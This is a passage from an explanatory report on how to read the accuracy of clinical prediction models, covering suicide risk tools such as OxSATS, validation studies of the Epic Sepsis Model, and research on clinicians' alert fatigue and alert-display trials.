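An overseer can't use the PPV from a case-control study to judge how often a model's warnings will be right in a clinic unless someone recalculates it with the clinic's own base rate. One study in the meta-analysis compared emergency patients in Turkey who had attempted suicide with healthy people, and its model had a PPV of 83.5%. But 45% of the 218 people in the study had attempted suicide, because the researchers selected participants that way. With the same sensitivity (77.6%) and specificity (87.5%), the PPV would be about 12% in a population where 2.1% of people harm themselves in a year.

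Spittal and colleagues did this recalculation for all the case-control studies of self-harm, which is why the PPV in their table is 16% and not far higher. The case-control design still has an advantage after the recalculation, because it is easier to tell a patient who has attempted suicide from a healthy volunteer than to tell two distressed patients apart. This may be why the case-control studies have an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the cohort studies.

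### Earlier reviews

Reviews from before 2025 found similar results. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scales. The PPV was 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. In the better studies, the PPV for self-harm was 16.1%, about the same as the share of all self-harm patients who harm themselves again within a year, so the "high risk" label added almost no information.

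In 2019 Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 models that researchers had tested on separate data, and concluded that their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero". Most had a positive predictive value (PPV) below 1% for suicide. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 models and found a sensitivity of 44%, a specificity of 84% and a PPV of 2.8%. Machine learning seemed to do better than clinicians' judgement, but the difference could have been chance. Among the models that didn't use machine learning, those with a few risk factors did as well as those with many.

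### The case for treating everyone

Spittal and colleagues conclude that if a hospital reserves its most intensive care for patients above a high risk threshold, most of that care will go to people who would not have died by suicide, because the PPV is low. Most of the patients who do die will not receive it, because the models miss them. They also found that the models met only one of 12 standard criteria for a medical screening programme and partly met another.

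They recommend instead that every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm get a needs-based assessment. A clinician talks with the patient about why it happened, what might change, what difficult events lie ahead and what support the patient has. The clinician then treats the problems that treatment can reduce, such as drinking or depression, and offers aftercare that has worked in trials. None of these steps requires a prediction. Nielssen and colleagues make a similar case by comparing suicide prevention to infection control, where staff take the same precautions with every patient because they can't tell who is infectious.

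In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against using prediction tools after self-harm and asks for a psychosocial assessment. NHS England repeats that advice in its suicide prevention guidance, and Australia and New Zealand have similar guidelines. Guidance in the United States is more divided. The Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care, while the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends screening everyone over 12 in behavioural health services.

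Clinicians continue to assess suicide risk despite the guidelines. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (2025) notes that NICE still expects a treatment plan to include a "risk formulation", which draws on much the same factors as the old tools, and suggests that this ambiguity may be why the practice continues.

### The case for stating probabilities

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics are wrong to judge the models by their positive predictive value (PPV). A model's PPV changes with the threshold, and the right threshold depends on the decision the clinician is making. Even for a single decision, such as hospital admission, a clinician might reasonably set a higher threshold for a patient with a supportive family than for one who lives alone.

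Seyedsalehi and Fazel would prefer models to state probabilities, as heart-disease calculators do, instead of sorting patients into high and low risk, which treats everyone above the cutoff alike. They also say that an AUC below 0.8 is not unusually poor, since the best models for predicting which Covid-19 patients would deteriorate scored between 0.76 and 0.79. They would assess a model's usefulness separately, first by its net benefit and then in randomized trials. In 2024 they knew of no trial that had tested whether a suicide model improved patients' outcomes, and the 2025 trial of pop-up alerts in neurology clinics was too small to answer that question.

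Both sides have a stake in the argument. Fazel led the development of the prediction tool OxSATS, and four researchers contributed to both the 2025 meta-analysis and the earlier review that found risk scales useless.

A model should also be compared with the methods that hospitals already use. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) compared an algorithm with standard screening questions about suicide for 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 in a US emergency department, 495 of whom later attempted suicide. On the questions, 8.1% of patients screened positive. When the algorithm flagged the same number of patients from their medical records, it caught 51% of those who later made an attempt, against 37% for the questions, and its PPV was 16% against 11%. The comparison may favor the algorithm, because patients who screened positive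 got further assessment and help, which could have prevented some attempts and made correct warnings look like false alarms. The algorithm alone identified 125 of the 495 and the questions alone identified 55, so replacing the questions with the algorithm would have missed those 55 patients.

### Testing the probabilities: OxSATS

If an advisor states a probability, the number has to be right, but few developers of suicide prediction models have checked whether theirs are. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models. Researchers had tested only 14 on new populations, and developers had checked calibration for only 15. For 41 models, developers had artificially raised the share of suicidal patients in the training data, which inflates the predicted probabilities, and they had corrected for this in only one of these models.

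The review still found five models that performed adequately on new data, and the median AUC it reports for such tests, 0.81, is comparable to that of models in other areas of medicine. But even the better models tended to overestimate the highest risks. Two of the five predict suicide within 90 days of a medical visit, and they overestimated the risk for the top 0.5% of visits by a factor of two to four. An advisor that warns only about extreme cases would be using its least reliable estimates.

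In *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues (2023) present OxSATS, the Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm, which they built from the records of 53,172 people in Sweden who had received care after self-harm. A clinician enters 11 facts, such as the patient's age, sex, recent medication and method of self-harm, and gets the probability of suicide within 6 and 12 months. The median 12-month probability was 0.8%. The researchers had planned a 5% cutoff for "higher risk", but so few patients reached it that they also reported results for cutoffs of 1% and 2%.

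With a 1% cutoff, OxSATS flagged 82% of the patients who died by suicide within 12 months in the Swedish regions set aside for testing, far more than the 45% in the meta-analysis. But its specificity was only 54%, so nearly half of all patients scored above the cutoff. The base rate in these regions was 1.1%. These figures imply a risk of about 2% for patients above the cutoff and about 0.4% for those below it, a real difference but a small one to base a label on. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge the low PPV and say that a high score should therefore not lead to anything harmful or determine whether a patient is admitted.

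*External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, September 2026) reports the first test of OxSATS in England. The study included 16,130 people who had gone to a hospital in Oxford after self-harm, 106 of whom died by suicide within a year. The tool ranked patients almost as well as in Sweden, with a concordance index (a version of the AUC for events over time) of 0.73 compared with 0.77. But its probabilities were much too high. Only 57 people died for every 100 deaths it predicted, partly because suicide was less common among these patients than among the Swedish ones.

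Lagerberg and colleagues then adjusted the formula until predicted and actual deaths matched. Since they made the adjustment with data from the same patients, the match doesn't show that the new probabilities would be right at another hospital, or even at the same one in later years. The original cutoffs also no longer apply, because a patient who scored above 1% before the adjustment might now score below it. A hospital that wants to show its clinicians percentages needs its own record of deaths to check them against. With a base rate of 0.7%, recording even a few dozen deaths requires thousands of patients.

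*Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* (2026) describes new models for people with schizophrenia-spectrum and bipolar disorders. The models' probabilities closely matched the observed risks, but because suicide is rare, their positive predictive value was low at every threshold.

### How accurate a model has to be

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated the PPV a model would need for its use to be cost-effective. They simulated US adults who have a primary care doctor. In the simulation, a model flags some of them each year, and a doctor gives each flagged patient a short assessment that costs $76. The patient then gets either a safety plan with follow-up telephone calls or a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Ross and colleagues counted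 an intervention as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each year of healthy life gained.

| | Safety plan and calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| PPV needed for attempts if the intervention works half as well | 1.6% | 3.4% |

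*Requirements at 95% specificity, counting only health care costs.*

These thresholds are very low. At a PPV of 0.07% for deaths, about 1,400 patients get calls for each one who would otherwise die. Since the calls prevent only 17% of attempts, preventing one death requires calling about 8,400 flagged patients, at a cost of roughly $1.4 million before any savings. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors accept similar odds in other areas of medicine. For example, US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly stroke risk is between 0.6% and 2%.

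Three existing models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at 95% specificity, which is enough to justify the calls and, for one model, the therapy. This result depends on how much a health system will pay. If the limit is $50,000 for each year of healthy life, a model would need a sensitivity of 57% to justify even the calls, and none of the three reaches that.

The weakest part of the calculation is its estimate of how much the interventions help, which comes mostly from people who had sought help in an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Someone who gets an unexpected call because of a computer's prediction may respond differently. Ross and colleagues therefore recommended pilot projects and thought it too early for large-scale use. Their calculation leaves out staff training, the cost of installing the software and any stigma from being flagged. It also leaves out alert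 fatigue, although a model with a specificity of 95% flags about one patient in 20.

Spittal and colleagues object that a model with a sensitivity of 17% or 36% misses more people than it finds, and many of those it misses could have benefited from the same intervention. Cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't address this objection, because it compares flagging some patients with flagging nobody and leaves out the option of helping everyone.

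### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree about how well the available help works, what harm a high-risk label does, and what happens to the people a model misses.

#### How well the help works

Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, 20 will die within a year without further help. The model flags 59 patients, including 10 of those 20. Suppose the interventions reduce deaths by as much as Ross and colleagues assumed for attempts, and work equally well for everyone.

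| Plan | Deaths prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy for 59 patients chosen at random | 0.6 | $64,000 |
| Calls for all 1,000 | 3.4 | $96,000 |
| Therapy for the 59 flagged patients | 5.3 | $64,000 |
| Therapy for the 59 flagged patients, calls for the other 941 | 7.0 | $155,000 |
| Therapy for all 1,000 | 10.6 | $1,088,000 |

Treating everyone prevents the most deaths, as the critics say. But if there are only 59 places in therapy, choosing patients with a model that has a PPV of 17% is far better than choosing at random. Fazel and colleagues argue that most health systems have too few places, because they can't offer 8 to 12 sessions of therapy to everyone who self-harms. The critics would reply that clinicians should choose by need after talking to each patient. The accuracy studies don't compare this with using the model, so it might work better or worse. Combining calls for everyone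 with therapy for some does better than either alone, so a hospital can use both universal care and prediction.

The ranking could change if flagged patients respond poorly to therapy. If therapy prevented only 10% of their deaths, it would save one person, while calls to everyone would save three. *Suicide prediction models* (2019), a critical review, concluded that existing tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good. But it also held that better tools could not be judged fairly without evidence on how well the interventions work, and more accuracy studies can't supply that evidence.

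#### The harm of a label

Critics of prediction often have in mind traditional hospital measures for high-risk patients, such as admission, sometimes against the patient's will, or constant observation. At a PPV of 6%, hospitals would impose these measures on about 16 people who would not have died by suicide for every one who would. Supporters usually have in mind a safety plan or a fuller assessment, which may also help patients who would not have died by suicide. Neither side wants a score to decide forced admission. But if a warning gives only the label "high risk", staff in a service that fears blame for a death may choose the most restrictive response.

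#### The people a model misses

A patient the model misses is worse off only if the lack of a warning changes their care. Missed patients get their usual care if the hospital uses the model only to give extra help to those it flags, but they lose some of that care if the hospital uses it to decide whom to send home early. Spittal and colleagues worry that a focus on risk assessment can be falsely reassuring and can distract staff from basic care, such as seeing every patient promptly after self-harm.

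How the advisor describes unflagged patients therefore matters as much as how it describes flagged ones. In the example, 10 of the 941 unflagged patients die by suicide within a year. Their risk of about 1.1% is roughly a hundred times the rate in the general population, so calling them "low risk" would be badly misleading.

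## Accuracy studies of hospital sepsis alerts

Hospital sepsis models can score the same patient hundreds of times in one stay, whereas suicide models usually score a patient once a month or once a visit. Researchers studying sepsis models therefore have to decide what counts as one prediction before they can calculate how often the predictions are right. For one widely used model at one group of hospitals, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 25% or 4%, depending on that decision.

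Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids is very important. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing, even though they can be certain of it afterwards, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

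### How the Epic Sepsis Model works

Epic Systems' sepsis model runs inside the health record software that the company sells to many US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each adult patient, using vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data. If the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chose, the software can alert a doctor or nurse.

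Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Version 2, from 2022, uses a more flexible type of machine learning, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

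Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and in their hospitals the PPV stayed below 50% even at the highest thresholds. The same score also means different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases took a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Atlanta.

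### Version 1

In 2021, Singh and other Michigan researchers published an independent test of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model flagged 18% of patients but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

At that PPV, clinicians would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. Re-evaluating patients at every high score to find sepsis within the next four hours would take 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all sepsis patients) who had not received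 timely antibiotics. Of the sepsis patients it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway.

Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which should produce more false alarms. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, however, because AUC doesn't depend on it. Singh attributed the gap mainly to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis.

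Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 sets of results for version 1 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got an AUC of 0.65. Nine of these sets came from a single study, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest were from the hospitals where sepsis was most common. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse in hospitals with more patients who had cancer or several conditions. An Epic spokesperson told the health journalist Vaidya that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital.

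### Warnings that come too late

An alert helps only if it arrives before the clinician has acted. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments that used version 1 of the model. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 31%. But in half of these sepsis cases, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Without those late alerts, the PPV would be about 19%. Only 550 alerts, or 7.6%, came within the six hours before onset. One possible cause of the delay is that the alert could appear only when someone opened the patient's chart.

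Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from late predictions by leaving out progressively more of the scores from 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
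| Only scores before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics could raise the score. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Early prediction is also harder because the record contains less information. The AUROC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians acted.

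Version 2 does better on this test. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system. Lead times also varied widely within health systems. In Oregon the median was 3.4 hours, but a quarter of correct alerts gave essentially no advance notice.

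Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from an AUC of 0.89 to 0.75, when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test. Doctors often order that test when they suspect sepsis, so version 2 may still get some of its accuracy from their suspicions. The AUC didn't fall when the researchers kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

### Version 2 at four health systems

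Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, using scores the model produced during routine care. Each system had first tuned the model on its own records. At each system, the researchers set the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases when they judged the model once per stay. They then kept that threshold and judged every 15-minute score separately, over three time horizons.

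| | Once per stay | Each score, next 4 hours | Each score, next 12 hours | Each score, rest of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 25–44% | 22–42% | 19–31% |
| PPV | 13–26% | 2–4% | 3–5% | 13–26% |
| Number needed to evaluate | about 4–8 | 24–69 | 21–35 | 4–8 |

*Lowest and highest results among the four systems. The first number needed to evaluate is calculated from the PPV.*

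Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had a PPV of 7% to 14% per stay for the same patients. But the 60% sensitivity overstates how well version 2 detects sepsis. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

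### Why the same model gets such different numbers

Two hypothetical patients can reproduce most of the pattern. The first has a high score from arrival until sepsis begins 20 hours later. The second also has a high score for 20 hours but never develops sepsis. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so it produces 80 high scores for each.

| Way of counting | Correct | False | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
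| Once per patient | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each score, next 4 hours | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| Each score, next 12 hours | 48 | 112 | 30% |
| Each score, rest of stay | 80 | 80 | 50% |

With a four-hour horizon, only the first patient's last 16 scores count as correct. The earlier 64 count as false alarms, even though this patient did develop sepsis. With a longer horizon, more of them count as correct.

Sensitivity falls when each score is judged separately, because a patient's score may be above the threshold for only part of the period before sepsis. Suppose a third patient's score rises above the threshold only in the last hour. The model catches this case if it is judged once per stay, but if it is judged on every score in the last four hours, only 4 of the 16 are above the threshold, for a sensitivity of 25%. Counting every score also gives long stays more weight. The median patient had 93 scores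 at Michigan but only 11 at MetroHealth.

None of these counts quite matches a clinician's work. A nurse who has just examined a patient won't repeat the examination after each of the next 40 high scores, so the figure of 24 to 69 evaluations overstates the effort if the hospital suppresses repeated alerts. The once-per-stay figure understates it, because it counts even very early alerts as fully correct. In Oregon, a quarter of correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis, when a doctor who responded might well have found nothing wrong.

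#### The Tufts study

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of evaluation at three hospitals near Boston. The study used version 2 of the model without local tuning, with an alert threshold of 25, and clinicians did not see the scores. It covered 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis.

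Judged per patient, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct alarm. In the second analysis, the researchers checked every hour whether a patient's highest score in the past two hours had reached the threshold, and whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct alarm.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method favours the model. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which nobody can identify in advance, and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. But half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

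The AUC of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found for individual scores. The lack of local tuning and the method of calculation may each explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of admission, but an hour-by-hour comparison doesn't measure whether a model scores new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days.

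Judging patients by their highest score can also make a model look worse. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. The researchers followed patients with sepsis only until onset, but the others until discharge or for up to seven days. The longer a patient is followed, the more likely a high score by chance. When the researchers cut the records of patients without sepsis to comparable lengths, the AUC for the highest-score method rose by 0.08. Whether the method makes a model look better or worse therefore depends on which group researchers follow for longer.

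### How a false alarm can silence a correct one

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce alert fatigue. In the Berlin data, at a threshold that caught 80% of cases, muting further alarms for four hours after each one cut alarms for each patient without sepsis from 0.55 to 0.14 an hour. But it cut alarms for each patient with sepsis by about the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour, so the remaining alarms were no more accurate. Wong and colleagues also found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

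Muting can also hide the alerts that matter most. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The PPV was still about 4%. Their supplement illustrates the cause with a case like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Midnight | The score passes the threshold and the system sends an alert. Muting begins. |
| 6 a.m. | The score is high again, but the system stays silent. |
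| 8 a.m. | Muting ends. |
| 10 a.m. | Sepsis begins. |

The midnight alert counts as false because sepsis begins at 10 a.m., more than eight hours later. An alert at 6 a.m. would be correct and give four hours' warning, but the midnight alert mutes the system until 8 a.m. If the score is still high then, the system can send another alert, with only two hours left. Patients who are about to develop sepsis are especially likely to have early alerts, so muting affects them more than others.

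In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation of a muted system, 10,063 patients were still in hospital without sepsis twelve hours after admission, and 41 of them would develop it within eight hours. The system sent alerts for 4 of the 41 and for 79 patients who would not develop sepsis.

Some of the other 37 patients had probably set off an alert earlier, so clinicians would have had some warning about them. A nurse who kept a close watch after that alert might not need another. The danger is greater if the nurse examined the patient, found nothing and dismissed the alert, because the system then sends no further alert as the patient gets worse. The simulation can't show how often this would happen, since no clinician responded to the alerts.

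### What counts as sepsis

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to medical records. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals and checked the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
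| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

*PPV and warning time are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms.*

The definitions differ in the evidence they require and in how they set the time sepsis began. Sepsis-3 requires signs of a suspected infection, such as a culture and antibiotics, together with worsening organ function. SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, and the Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment. The model had its highest AUC with SEP-1, but its PPV, the share of alerts that were correct, was higher with Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many patients met that definition.

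Definitions that depend on doctors' orders can also make alerts look more accurate than they are. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ function is already worsening, the patient may meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because clinicians at their four health systems saw the alerts. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 replaced version 1, which suggests the effect was small. The silent tests at Tufts and Mass General Brigham avoid the problem. But a patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated would not count as a case under Sepsis-3 in any of these studies.

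### Which figure an overseer needs

At Emory, a display could accurately show a nurse that 25% of flagged patients develop sepsis during their stay, or that 4% of high scores precede sepsis within four hours. A nurse deciding whether to interrupt other work to examine a patient needs the four-hour figure, and could badly overestimate the urgency from the whole-stay figure. The whole-stay figure suits a slower decision, such as whether to add the patient to a sepsis watchlist, which is the use Wong and colleagues suggest.

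The figure should also be based on the alerts that clinicians receive. If a hospital mutes repeated alerts, it should calculate the PPV with muting switched on. The hospital should also exclude alerts that appear after sepsis has begun, since including them in Houston raised the apparent PPV from about 19% to 31%. One figure for the whole hospital may not be enough. Over an eight-hour horizon, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. At Tufts, the per-patient PPV was 23% for patients under 34 and 14% for those over 69, although the model caught only 35% of cases in the younger group and 67% in the older one.

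Hospitals can check these figures far more easily than suicide predictions, because sepsis is much more common. MetroHealth alone recorded 1,850 cases in about a year. If 20 of a hospital's last 500 alerts preceded sepsis within four hours, the PPV is 4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Finding out whether the alerts save lives requires trials.

The display also has to show why a patient has no alert. The score may be low, the system may have muted a high score, or the system may still be waiting for a blood count. If the screen looks the same in all three cases, a clinician could mistake a muted high score for a low one.

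## How clinicians respond: alert logs and hospital trials

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts that hospital software shows them. Drug alerts, which warn a prescriber of an allergy or a dangerous combination, have the longest record. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, closing them without following their advice. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives the same range for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

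Clinicians are right to ignore useless alerts, so the share of alerts they ignore is not by itself a measure of alert fatigue, though people often treat it as one. Alert fatigue is a fall in attention or response caused by receiving many alerts, most of them false or unhelpful.

### Overload and justified dismissal

Several studies have found that clinicians respond less when they get more alerts. In 2017, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts when they received more per patient visit and when more of the alerts were repeats. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study by Slight and colleagues of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer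 than 10. One explanation is that people switch from deliberate reasoning to quick habit when they get too many alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that once overriding becomes a habit, clinicians also miss the few alerts that could prevent harm.

These comparisons don't prove that the number of alerts caused the weaker response. Nurses who get more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time, and clinicians have often already considered and rejected an alert that repeats. The studies therefore don't show how much an extra alert weakens the response to all the others, which is needed to estimate the harm of adding one.

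Clinicians also override alerts for good reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 60% of them and had to pick a reason from a list. In 88% of the overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk with the patient, which are all sensible responses to one high reading. But the log records only what they said they would do, and someone in a hurry may pick the first reason listed.

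Some alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that told hospital nurses to request a suicide assessment but offered no way to make the request. The alert was triggered by old entries in the patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than by the reason for the current admission. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another purpose. One participant said the hospital's ineffective alerts caused them no fatigue because nobody relied on them.

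The override rate can't distinguish good judgement from exhausted attention. Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 5%, so that 50 are correct, and clinicians override 900. The same log could come from two very different hospitals:

| | Clinicians judge each alert well | Clinicians accept alerts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
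| False alerts accepted | 50 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

A real hospital has to check a sample of overridden alerts against what happened to the patients to find out which of these hospitals it resembles. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends tracking how many alerts each group of staff receives, how many require action, how quickly staff respond, why they override alerts and what harm follows. Even these measures can miss some of what clinicians do, because a clinician may close an alert and examine the patient anyway, or may have started treatment an hour earlier.

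A higher acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* mentions a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted a larger share of those that remained. But removing useless alerts raises the share worth accepting, so the acceptance rate could have risen even if doctors had never been overloaded.

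### Pop-ups and passive icons

Assigning displays at random avoids some of these problems. The trial by Walsh and colleagues in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee varied only how an alert reached the clinician. When a patient's predicted risk of attempting suicide within 30 days was at least 2%, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the summary panel of the patient's record. In about half of these visits, chosen at random, a window offering a screening form also popped up. In the rest, the clinician had to hover over the words to see that window.

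| | Pop-up | Passive icon | Previous year, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by high-risk patients | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 42% | 4% | – |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% | 8% |

The documented assessments are the better measure of what clinicians did. After a pop-up, clinicians chose to screen in 121 visits, but their notes record an assessment in only 63 of these. In the other 58, they may have asked about suicide without writing it down, or may have clicked the button just to clear the screen. With the passive icon, clinicians documented an assessment less often than in the same clinics a year earlier, when there was no alert. The patients may have differed between the two years, but the icon didn't prompt many assessments.

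The trial can't show how long the effect of a pop-up lasts. Its 71 clinicians saw an average of about four pop-ups each over six months, too few to cause much fatigue. Clinicians who see several a day might respond very differently.

The trial was also too small to show whether the pop-ups prevented suicide attempts. In the earlier test of this model, an attempt followed about 0.45% of such predictions. At that rate, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in attempts would need about 78,000 flagged visits in each group, which the Vanderbilt clinics would take more than a century to produce.

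*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, whose main outcome is suicide attempts. It covers the behavioural health clinics of three US health systems, each treating at least 50,000 patients a year in those clinics. The clinics introduce the model in random order. Clinicians there already ask patients about suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, and normally do a fuller assessment only if the patient reports having them often. When the model flags a patient, the clinician is expected to do the fuller assessment even if the patient skipped the question or denied such thoughts. Clinicians decide on treatment themselves, partly because patients and clinicians feared that a flag could lead to coercion.

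### The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts

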